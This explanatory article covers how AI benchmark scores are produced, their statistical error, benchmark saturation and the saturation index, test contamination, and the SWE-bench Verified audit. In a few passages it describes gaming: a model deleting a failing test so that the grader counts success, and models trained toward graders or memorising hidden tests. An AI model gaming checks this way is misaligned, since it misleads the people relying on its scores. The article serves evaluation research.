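# Benchmark saturation and the spread of AI tests in hacking, mathematics and export control

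## How an AI benchmark produces a score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, outside testers rerun the benchmarks, and businesses consult the results when they choose a model. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, one speaker said that most benchmarks stay useful for months and very good ones for a year or two. Researchers keep building harder tests and tests in new areas, including offensive hacking, research mathematics and export-control law. What a score can show depends on how the tester produced it.

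### From one item to an average

An imaginary benchmark has 400 multiple-choice science questions, each called an item. The tester puts each item into a prompt, the text the model receives, along with instructions on how to answer. The testing company Vals AI gives a real example on its results page for *GPQA Diamond*, a benchmark of 198 graduate-level science questions. In the example, two quantum states last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the model must pick the energy difference that would let a physicist tell them apart. A short-lived state has a slightly uncertain energy, here by a little under 10⁻⁶ electronvolts, and only one of the four options, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger than that uncertainty. The prompt includes instructions to reason step by step and then give the chosen letter in a set phrase.

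A grader, which may be an answer key, a program, a proof checker, a person or another model, then marks the response. For the physics item, a short piece of pattern-matching code searches the response for wording such as "answer is (C)" and compares the letter with the key. A response that ends "I choose C" scores zero, even though the letter is right, because the pattern doesn't match that wording. Coding benchmarks usually grade by running the model's program against a set of tests. Where answers are open-ended, many testers use a second language model as the judge. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises them to check such a judge against human judgements on a representative sample. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

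The scaffold is the software that connects the model to each test item and can give it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A multiple-choice question needs hardly any scaffolding, since the software only has to send the prompt and collect the reply. If the task is to repair a faulty program, the scaffold has to run the commands that the model writes, return the output, and repeat this until the model stops or reaches a limit.

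The same model can score higher if it is allowed more attempts at each item. Models generate text partly at random, so a model can get an item right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Suppose a model answers 320 of the 400 items correctly every time and the other 80 half of the time. With one attempt at each item, it averages 320 + 40 = 360 correct answers, or 90%. Under a rule called pass@k, an item counts as solved if any of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With four attempts, that chance is 15/16 for each uncertain item, so the model solves 75 of the 80 on average and its score rises to 98.75%.

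Best of k suits tasks where success is easy to check, such as writing attack code, which either breaks into the system or fails. The single-attempt score is more useful to someone who asks a medical question and has to act on the first reply. Best of k is close to useless on a four-option test, since blind guessing with four attempts would score about 68%.

### How much chance there is in a score

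The last step is to divide the number of correct answers by 400. The result still carries error, because a different 400 questions on the same subjects would have given a somewhat different percentage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. If s is the fraction correct and n the number of items, the standard error of the score is

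√(s(1 − s)/n).

With s = 0.9 and n = 400, the standard error is √(0.09/400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the interval around the published 90% runs from about 87% to 93%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

Averaging repeated runs reduces the standard error, but only up to a point. In the example above, part of the 1.5-point standard error comes from the model's inconsistency on the 80 uncertain items, and the rest comes from the choice of items. Averaging five runs lowers the standard error to 1.1 points. No number of runs would bring it below 1.0, because repetition does not reduce the error from the choice of items.

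Whether that second part should count depends on the claim being made. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. After five runs of the imaginary test, the error is 0.5 points for the first quantity and 1.1 points for the second. Two models can therefore differ reliably on the benchmark while the evidence that they differ in the wider skill remains weak. Published scores seldom come with a statement of which claim they support.

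If two models score 90% and 93% on the same 400 items, an analyst who has only those percentages would calculate a standard error of about 2 points for the difference, so the 3-point gap could be luck. But models tend to get the same items wrong. Miller recommends subtracting the scores item by item, which removes the variation that the two models share. If their item scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.4 points and the gap becomes statistically significant. Readers of a leaderboard can rarely do this because it requires the item-level results.

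All of this assumes that the questions are independent. But some reading tests have many questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will miss several of them. On one such test, DROP, Miller found that accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

### Why one model can have several published scores

A formula can capture sampling error but not the other uncertainty in a benchmark score. Two testers who report on the same benchmark have often run different procedures. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared four popular code libraries for GPQA Diamond and found that they differed in their prompts and default randomness settings. The effect on that test was small. When Epoch AI tried various prompts and settings on one of OpenAI's open models, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread too small to distinguish from noise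 on a test of 198 questions.

Scaffolds make a much larger difference. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 points and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. Testers who want to compare models use the same scaffold for all of them, while those who want to know the most a model can do use the best scaffold available for it and get a higher score.

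Scores can also disagree because of the token budget. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and a model generally does better when it reasons at greater length before answering. Vals AI lists xAI's Grok 3 Mini twice on GPQA Diamond, at 79.3% with about 8,200 tokens per question and at 73.0% with 3,600. The higher score came with more tokens, as expected, but the test has too few questions for the gap to be conclusive. If the budget is too small for the model to finish, the cut-off response counts as wrong.

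The choice of model that grades the answers can shift a score noticeably. So can the choice of company whose servers run the tested model, because some return empty replies or cut them short. Epoch AI also cites the developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service test between two ways of connecting to its model. The set of problems can vary too. OpenAI once reported SWE-bench Verified results on 477 of the 500 problems because it had trouble running the others.

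Published scores are still useful. Epoch AI reports that developers' own scores on GPQA Diamond agree with those from independent runs. Disagreements grow with the amount of software around the model, so there is reason to read scores on agentic tests differently from scores on question-and-answer tests.

### Different kinds of test

A question-and-answer test grades the text of a reply, as with the physics item. An agentic test has the model work in a computer environment and grades the result. One task in the agentic benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, requires the model to fit a statistical network to data. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that some models begin by installing a large set of standard data tools. This works if the test machine has plenty of memory, but if memory is tight, the machine halts the run before the model has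 written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and pass either way. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the whole benchmark with one model and one scaffold, changing only the computing resources. Scores differed by 6 points between the most and least generous settings. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of under 3 points on such tests unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

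Benchmarks also differ in who can see the questions. Those in MMLU, a broad knowledge test from 2020, came from free online sources, and the whole test was posted on the web. Anyone can check such a test for errors, but its questions and answers can also end up in the text used to train later models. This problem is known as contamination, and it means a high score may reflect memory. Private tests withhold the questions or the answers. NIST has started a programme of this kind, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that it tests models on data they have not seen before. Outsiders cannot check withheld material for mistakes, however. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because a tester who runs a model on its developer's servers sends the developer every question.

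The third distinction is between capability, which is what a model can do when it tries, and propensity, which is what it tends to do when left to choose. For example, a model given a program that fails a test may be capable of repairing the fault but have a propensity to delete the test instead when nothing prevents it. If the grader checks only whether all remaining tests pass, it counts the deletion as a success and inflates the capability score. Refusing a task the model could do lowers the score, which is why the International Network asks testers to report whether a model's safeguards were on.

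To measure capability, testers also have to look for the prompt and settings that get the best results from a model, and they can easily end up tuning these to the same items that produce the score. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests tuning on 70–80% of the items and reporting results only on the 20–30% held back. For the imaginary benchmark, that would leave about 100 items, and at a score of 90% the standard error would double to 3 points. The guide allows a smaller tuning share for very large benchmarks, but few of the best-known ones are large enough to be split without losing much precision.

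### History: from GLUE to GPQA

The current practice of replacing one general test with a harder one goes back to GLUE, a 2018 set of nine English language-understanding tasks with private test data. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports that the best average score rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 on 24 May 2019, and that non-expert people scored 87.1. By early July a model had reached 88.4, passing the human score little more than a year after GLUE's launch.

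GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, was already out. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) kept the two hardest GLUE tasks and added others on which people still beat a strong model by a wide margin. Models closed that margin almost as fast as they had on GLUE. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) described performance on SuperGLUE as essentially human-level about a year after its release, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) records a score of 90.3 for Microsoft's DeBERTa, against 89.8 for humans. For both GLUE and SuperGLUE, these dates show when models passed the human average. Models could still differ above that average, so about a year is only a rough estimate of how long each test could distinguish the leading models.

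Hendrycks and colleagues moved from testing everyday language to testing subjects that people have to study. Their test, MMLU, came out in September 2020 with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing and the team's estimate of 89.8% for experts. The next test in the line appeared about three years later. That gap is only a loose guide to MMLU's useful life, because top scores may have bunched together before or after researchers wanted a harder test.

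The successor, *GPQA* (Rein and Bowman, 2023), came out in November 2023 and has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with or working towards a doctorate in the field scored 65%. Skilled non-experts scored 34% with web access and more than half an hour per question. The best set-up using GPT-4 scored 39%, according to the paper's abstract. Testers came to rely on the 198-question Diamond subset, which keeps questions that the experts got right and most non-experts got wrong.

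GPQA took about two and a half years to saturate, meaning that top scores were so near the ceiling that they no longer told the best models apart. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* called it "clearly saturated" but noted its "remarkable staying power". Vals AI has since stopped running it on new models. On Vals AI's final list, dated 1 September 2026, the first and tenth models are 2.3 points apart, and each score has a standard error of roughly 1.5.

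## What it means for a benchmark to be saturated

Researchers use "saturated" loosely. In an interview with Stanford HAI, a Stanford University institute, a researcher named Parli said that models were reaching 80–90% accuracy on most benchmarks, leaving little room to improve. Other people call a test saturated once models match human scores. A test that is saturated in either sense may or may not still distinguish between the best models.

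*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition on that ability. A benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score achievable in practice. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. A stagnated benchmark can become useful again because a better model can still score well above the others, which a saturated benchmark leaves no room for.

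Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on which models are tested, when, and under what procedure, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of AI evaluation. The same test can be saturated for one group of models and informative for another. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. When its successor came out in March 2026, The Decoder, a technology news site, called ARC-AGI-2 effectively saturated. The test had little left to show about the largest models, but small systems could still improve a great deal. The winners of the 2025 contest on these puzzles, who used a small model, had scored only 24%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the foundation that runs the contest. A year later the winning score was 91%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

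A developer's failure to report a benchmark score is weak evidence that the benchmark is saturated. OpenAI and Anthropic did not report scores for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, although Indian developers still get their strongest results on those two tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) attributes many such omissions to saturation but notes that a developer may also leave out a test because of its cost or for marketing reasons.

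### Beating people and mastering the task

A benchmark can still rank models after all of them have passed the human score. Suppose people average 80% on the imaginary 400-question test, and the five best models score between 82% and 96%. The 14-point gap between the first and fifth models is more than six standard errors, so the test still separates them easily. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of the definition partly because many benchmarks don't have them, and researchers have measured the existing ones inconsistently.

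If a test covers a skill well and the best models all score near the top, they have probably acquired the skill. But saturation alone doesn't prove mastery. If a test's 400 questions cover only the easier parts of a subject, five models can all score 95% and still differ widely on the harder parts. Each model's 20 wrong answers may come from faulty questions or from real failures, and the score is the same in both cases.

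### How the saturation index works

Akhtar and colleagues turn the definition into a number, the saturation index, by comparing the gap between the first and fifth models on a leaderboard with the statistical error in that gap. They start by replacing the number of questions, n, with a smaller "effective" number:

n_eff = n^0.5.

If s₁ and s₅ are the first and fifth scores, written as fractions, the standard error of the gap is

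SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff).

This is the same sampling-error formula that applies to a single score, with the two models' variances added together. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE,

and the index is

S = exp(−R²).

If the first and fifth models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to its error, S falls quickly towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues sort values of S into five bins: very low (under 0.01), low (0.01 to 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), high (0.7 to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above). They count a benchmark as saturated if S is 0.7 or higher.

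On the same 400-question test, the first model, at 95%, and the fifth, at 92%, are 3 percentage points apart. The effective size is √400 = 20, and the variance terms are 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736, so the standard error is √(0.1211/20) = 0.078, or 7.8 percentage points. This gives R = 0.03/0.078 = 0.39 and S = exp(−0.15) = 0.86, which puts the benchmark in the high bin.

Anyone can repeat the calculation using only a public leaderboard. It works for scores that are averages over a fixed set of questions, but scores from pass@k or a model judge need a different estimate of the error.

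### How much the exponent matters

The result depends heavily on the exponent of 0.5, which is a choice. Under ordinary sampling theory for independent questions, the standard error is based on all 400 and equals √(0.1211/400) = 0.0174, so R rises to 1.72 and S drops to 0.05. The benchmark moves from the high bin to the low one, although the questions and scores are the same. With the full n, the formula can therefore give a "low" rating to a benchmark whose first and fifth models are not significantly different, since 1.72 is still below the 1.96 that a 95% test requires.

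Akhtar and colleagues use the square root so that a test's size doesn't dominate its index. There is a case for some discount, because Miller's correction for grouped questions on DROP tripled the standard error, which is equivalent to discarding about eight-ninths of the questions. Differences between testers' set-ups also don't shrink as a test gets longer. But the square root is a very large discount, and it grows with the test. It is equivalent to keeping one question in 20 from a test of 400 and one in 100 from a test of 10,000.

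The "high" label therefore applies a different standard to small and large tests. S reaches 0.7 when R is about 0.6. That cut-off matches an ordinary 95% significance test when the benchmark has roughly 116 questions. With 10,000 questions, a benchmark can still count as saturated when the first and fifth models are nearly six ordinary standard errors apart. If scores are around 90%, that gap is about 2.5 points, far too large to explain by chance in which questions were chosen.

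Akhtar and colleagues work through five real leaderboards. In the table below, the last column repeats their calculation with the full number of questions.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | S with n^0.5 | S with full n |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| LiveBench | Mixed skills, with regular updates | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
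| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | under 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | under 0.001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | under 0.001 (very low) |

All five benchmarks change bin, but their order stays the same. Neither exponent gives sensible labels for every benchmark. With the full n, MATH-500 is labelled as having low saturation, even though its top five models all scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. With the square root, the 11.4-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam is only 1.23 standard errors wide, so it would fail the paper's 95% test for telling models apart. Under ordinary sampling theory, the gap is almost nine standard errors wide.

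At least on these five leaderboards, the order stays the same while the labels change. The index is therefore more useful for comparing how tightly two benchmarks' top scores are bunched than for deciding whether a particular benchmark is saturated.

The formula also assumes the two models' errors are independent. With Miller's item-by-item comparison and a correlation of 0.5, the 3-point gap in the worked example would be statistically significant at the 95% confidence level using the full n.

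### The best observed score as the ceiling

The definition requires the top scores to be both alike and near the ceiling, but the index measures only whether they are alike. To tell whether they are near the ceiling, testers need to know where it is. Akhtar and colleagues use an empirical ceiling, the best score any model has achieved so far, so they don't have to assume that 100% is attainable. But this puts the leading model at the ceiling by definition, however low its score, so the index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation.

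S can have the same value for a test that nearly every model fails as for one that the models have almost completed. Suppose the best model gets 8% on the 400 questions and the fifth gets 5%. The variance term s(1 − s) is the same at 8% as at 92%, and at 5% as at 95%. The gap is again 3 points, so S is again 0.86.

Akhtar and colleagues warn against treating a tight cluster of low scores as a sign that a task is solved. They describe LiveBench, where the top models score about 79%, as a case of stagnation despite its index of 0.99. Their main finding is that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had at least 0.9. This is good evidence that top scores have bunched together on about half of the benchmarks in wide use, but not that models have run out of room to improve on half of them.

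On GPQA Diamond, the index reached the high bin while the best model was still more than 12 points short of a perfect score. The paper lists five leading scores from 2025, ranging from 87.7% for Grok 4 to 82.9% for GLM 4.6. With the test's 198 questions, these scores give an S of 0.88. The paper's table gives the size as 564 questions, which would lower S to 0.80, still in the high bin. The index alone does not show whether models could have gained the remaining points.

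### Low scores that later rose

Scores on ARC-AGI-1, a 2019 set of puzzles in the same grid format as ARC-AGI-2, stagnated for years and then jumped. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, they rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the benchmark's public practice puzzles, then scored 75.7%, and a version using 172 times as much computing scored 87.5%. The conference slides by Akhtar and Reuel (2026), which share the paper's title, cite this benchmark to show that a breakthrough in how models work can end stagnation.

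Even before o3, the low scores came only from general-purpose language models, which clustered near the floor. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper records about 20% in 2020 for a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations, and 53.5% in 2024 for an approach that continued training during the test. Anyone who looked only at general-purpose language models would have missed this evidence that much higher scores were possible.

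Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from near zero much faster. The benchmark puts a model into small turn-based games with no instructions and scores it on how few actions it needs compared with people. In March 2026 every frontier model scored below 1%, while people could solve all the games. The test procedure caused part of the difficulty. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement to letting the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move and having the software condense its history when it grew too long.

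Scores on ARC-AGI-3 had risen sharply by September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard scaffold, under which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a scaffold that preserves its reasoning. Faisal reports that in December the standard scaffold gave 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon. With reasoning preserved, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%. Because the leading models were tens of points apart with the standard scaffold but had almost no room to improve when their reasoning was preserved, any claim that ARC-AGI-3 is saturated has to specify the scaffold.

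### Ceilings below 100%

Faulty questions can put a benchmark's real ceiling below 100%. If the answer key is wrong for 20 of 400 questions, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%. A leading model at 95% then has no headroom left, even though the leaderboard seems to show 5 points. The best observed score is a better estimate of the ceiling in this case than 100%. A model could score above 95% only by matching some of the wrong answers, which wouldn't show greater skill. SWE-bench Verified has faults of this kind, because some of its tests reject working fixes.

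If an auditor removes the 20 bad questions, the leader has 380 out of 380. The fifth model, at 92%, had 368 correct answers, and if all of those were on sound questions, its new score is 96.8%. The index, still with the square root, falls from 0.86 to 0.53, which indicates only moderate saturation. Removing the bad questions removes some noise, but part of the drop comes from a flaw in the formula, which assigns a standard error of zero to a score of 100%, as though the model could never get another question wrong. If all five models scored 100%, the benchmark would be as saturated as possible, but the formula would divide zero by zero and give no value.

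Some tasks may have a lower ceiling even when the answer key has no mistakes. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task's "reliability ceiling" as the share of uncertainty about the right output that the prompt can resolve. A fully specified mathematical problem determines its answer, so its ceiling is 100%. A request for a short story leaves much to the reader's taste, and a larger model can't recover information missing from the prompt.

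Majumdar then applied the saturation index to benchmarks in four areas. The mathematics benchmarks with high index values all had near-perfect top scores. Most of the writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one of them had high index values. Two question-answering tests with ambiguous questions, Natural Questions and QuAC, also had tightly bunched scores far below 100%. The theory predicts this pattern, but a weakness in writing shared by current models could also produce stagnant scores, so the index values alone do not establish that these scores have reached a permanent limit.

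Evidence about a benchmark's highest achievable score has to come from outside the leaderboard. For ARC-AGI-3, results from people who solved the games showed in March 2026 that AI scores below 1% were nowhere near the limit. Human results can prove that an item is solvable, even though the human average is a poor threshold for saturation. On a writing benchmark, where there is no single correct answer, testers could instead measure how often human judges agree, since no model can satisfy two judges who want different things.

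## Why benchmarks saturate

Top scores can bunch together for at least five reasons. The models may have become good at the task, or their developers may have trained them for that particular test. The questions may have leaked into the training data. The test may have too few questions to show small differences between models, or enough faulty questions that all good models score about the same. A leaderboard can look much the same in each case, so other evidence is needed to find the cause.

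### Real gains in ability

If models have improved at a skill, their scores should also rise on questions that nobody could have trained them on. On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking there, describes three broad jumps in ability. Around the time of GPT-4, models became able to do many of the easier question-answering tests. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, then saturated several mathematics tests. Most recently, coding agents began to complete tasks that benchmark designers had expected to be hard.

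New contest problems give cleaner evidence than old benchmarks. The USA Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, so the 2026 problems had little time to reach the training data. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on them, compared with 42.3% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Overview*, an outside summary of the report that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview.

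Epoch AI saw a similar gain on MirrorCode, in which a model must rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy, without the source code. Models saturated many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out, so no developer could have tuned a model to it. Memorization may still have helped, because some of the original programs are open source and the training data may have included their code.

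### Training for a particular test

A developer can raise a benchmark score without showing the model any test questions. It can generate similar practice problems, drill the model in the answer format, or guess what the grader rewards. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing". Some benchmaxxing teaches a real skill, since a model that has practised on thousands of coding problems may well be better at coding. If the skill is real, the gain should carry over to altered versions of the test and to related tasks.

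DeepSWE, a coding benchmark released in May 2026, uses tasks written from scratch because older coding tests take theirs from public code histories, which, according to VentureBeat, often include the exact solution. Another benchmark, MaxxBench, changes the requirements or starting code in 89 DeepSWE tasks and updates the grading to match. In November, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported that two Chinese models scored lower on the modified tasks than on the originals. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%.

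Tuning would produce drops of this size, but the altered tasks may also be harder. Testers could separate the two explanations by running both versions on a model that had no exposure to DeepSWE or anything built to resemble it. If its score fell just as far, the alterations would explain the drop.

LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* looked at neighbouring tasks instead. Kimi K3 scored close to the best American models on coding, but about the same as the older Claude Opus 4.6 on LatchBio's biology benchmarks. Models can be better at coding than at biology for ordinary reasons, so the uneven scores alone are weak evidence that K3 was trained to do well on benchmarks. LatchBio also found that K3 kept referring to a "grader", even in tasks that had none. This is stronger evidence because it suggests that K3 formed the habit in training, on tasks where it had to satisfy a grader.

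### Test questions in the training data

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways contamination can happen. A developer collecting text from the web may pick up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. The questions may also appear in examples used to teach a model to follow instructions, or someone may add them deliberately to get a higher score. Filters that search for exact wording miss paraphrases and translations.

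The clearest sign that a test has leaked into a model's training data is that the model reproduces test material it was never shown in the prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for this in four base models, which have been trained on large amounts of text but not yet trained further as assistants. The prompt contained several solved examples and one test question. The researchers let the model keep writing after its answer, then compared the output with the rest of the test. They counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any options or context, and the reference answer.

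Some models wrote out one test item after another. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a problem from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, then wrote out the next four in order, reproducing the original's misspelling of "example". The table shows how much of HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, leaked. Its last two columns give each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, before and after the researchers marked every leaked item wrong.

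| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

HumanEval has 164 problems, of which 158 leaked. ERNIE solved all 164, but its adjusted score credits only the six unleaked problems and still divides by 164. The result is 3.66%, which drops ERNIE from first place to last. The adjusted score is a lower bound on ERNIE's ability, since a model may be able to solve a leaked problem without remembering it.

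Judging from the published figures, ERNIE correctly answered about 92% of the leaked GSM8K questions and 86% of the others. The 6-point difference isn't a reliable measure of how much the leak helped, because the model may also have trained on the other questions without reproducing them exactly in this experiment. A new set of equally difficult questions would give a better estimate.

Contamination contributes to saturation when most of the leading models have learned the same answers. It can also widen the gap between scores, as in the table, where it affects one model far more than the rest and gives that model a 5-point lead.

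Test contamination can also occur after the base model is built. Coding agents are usually graded by hidden tests, so an agent that knows a rule found only in those tests has probably seen them. One task in the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the task never mentions them. Across the benchmark, an automatic judge found possible hidden rules in 34 of 66 such lists, compared with 6 of 66 for the earlier Kimi K3.

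A model could guess conventional vocal ranges from a harmony textbook, so that example is weak evidence on its own. Schaeffer and Räuker found stronger evidence in an earlier experiment, which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* partly repeated. They edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and K3.1 still followed the hidden rule.

Answers can also leak during a test. Anthropic lowered two of Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, after discovering more "unintended solutions". Each score fell by about a quarter of a point.

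It is much harder to prove that a model has not trained on test questions than to show that it has. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports a search of all their training data for overlap with 208 benchmarks. In the worst-affected part of the data, 0.026% of documents matched. A single document can contain an entire test, so the share of documents gives little idea of how many questions the models could have seen. The developers removed the matches for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method reliable for every kind of contamination and every stage of training.

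*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions leak first because they circulate more widely, which would leave the hardest questions as the best guide to ability. ERNIE's results don't fit that pattern across benchmarks, since the model reproduced 34.6% of GPQA's main set but nothing from HellaSwag, an easier test of everyday common sense. The argument could still hold within a single benchmark.

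### Too few questions

Small tests can't reliably separate models with similar scores, even when every question is sound and none has leaked. Suppose one model would get 95% of all possible questions right and another 94%. If their errors are independent, a test needs about 4,000 questions for a 1-point gap to reach the usual 95% significance level. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, comparing the models question by question reduces this to about 2,000. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, two models near 95% would have to be more than 4 points apart to reach the same significance level, assuming independent errors.

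This cause is the easiest to check, because testers can add questions of the same kind and see whether a consistent gap appears. Adding questions takes little work for multiple-choice tests but a lot for agentic ones, where each task needs its own software environment and a reliable way of grading the result.

### Faulty questions and the end of SWE-bench Verified

Faulty questions lower the highest score a model can get on a benchmark. Testers can find them by examining the questions that good models repeatedly fail, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified.

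The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers then widely reported scores on it when releasing models. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

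OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one set of tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description had left out. One problem described a single bug in a mathematics library, while its tests covered three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

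The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had struggled with. The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If all of them were impossible, the highest achievable score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time.

But some models had been solving problems that looked nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. One required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't clearly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter was added to the software around version 4.1.

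OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem, for up to 15 turns each, to see what they remembered. All three, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced details of some problems or their official fixes. Gemini needed only a problem's identification number to write out the fix. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest examples for leaks. OpenAI's account includes examples from each model but not the number of problems each had memorised, so it does not show how much memorisation raised their scores.

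On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. It said that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much models had been exposed to it during training.

Later scores show that the faulty problems did not set a fixed ceiling. In June, R&D World (2026) listed Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 95.5%. At that score, the model fails only about 22 of the 500 problems, so it must pass at least about 60 of the 82 the engineers found faulty. It may have memorized the official fixes or accurately predicted what the projects' maintainers would have written.

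Anthropic has evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, at least for the earlier Mythos Preview. *Overview* reports that the model's gains on SWE-bench remained after aggressive filtering for signs of memorisation. Such filters work best on copied code. They can miss cases where a model remembers one required name, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`, and writes the rest of the fix itself. The two companies' findings are therefore compatible, and neither shows how much of the rise in scores reflected real improvement.

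OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February but withdrew that advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher found faults in 200 tasks, and human engineers found faults in 249. Top scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Broken tasks can cap scores, but some raise them because their tests are so lenient that an incomplete fix passes, which partly explains how scores could exceed 70%. The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June, and that OpenAI did not name another replacement.

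### What 60 benchmarks have in common

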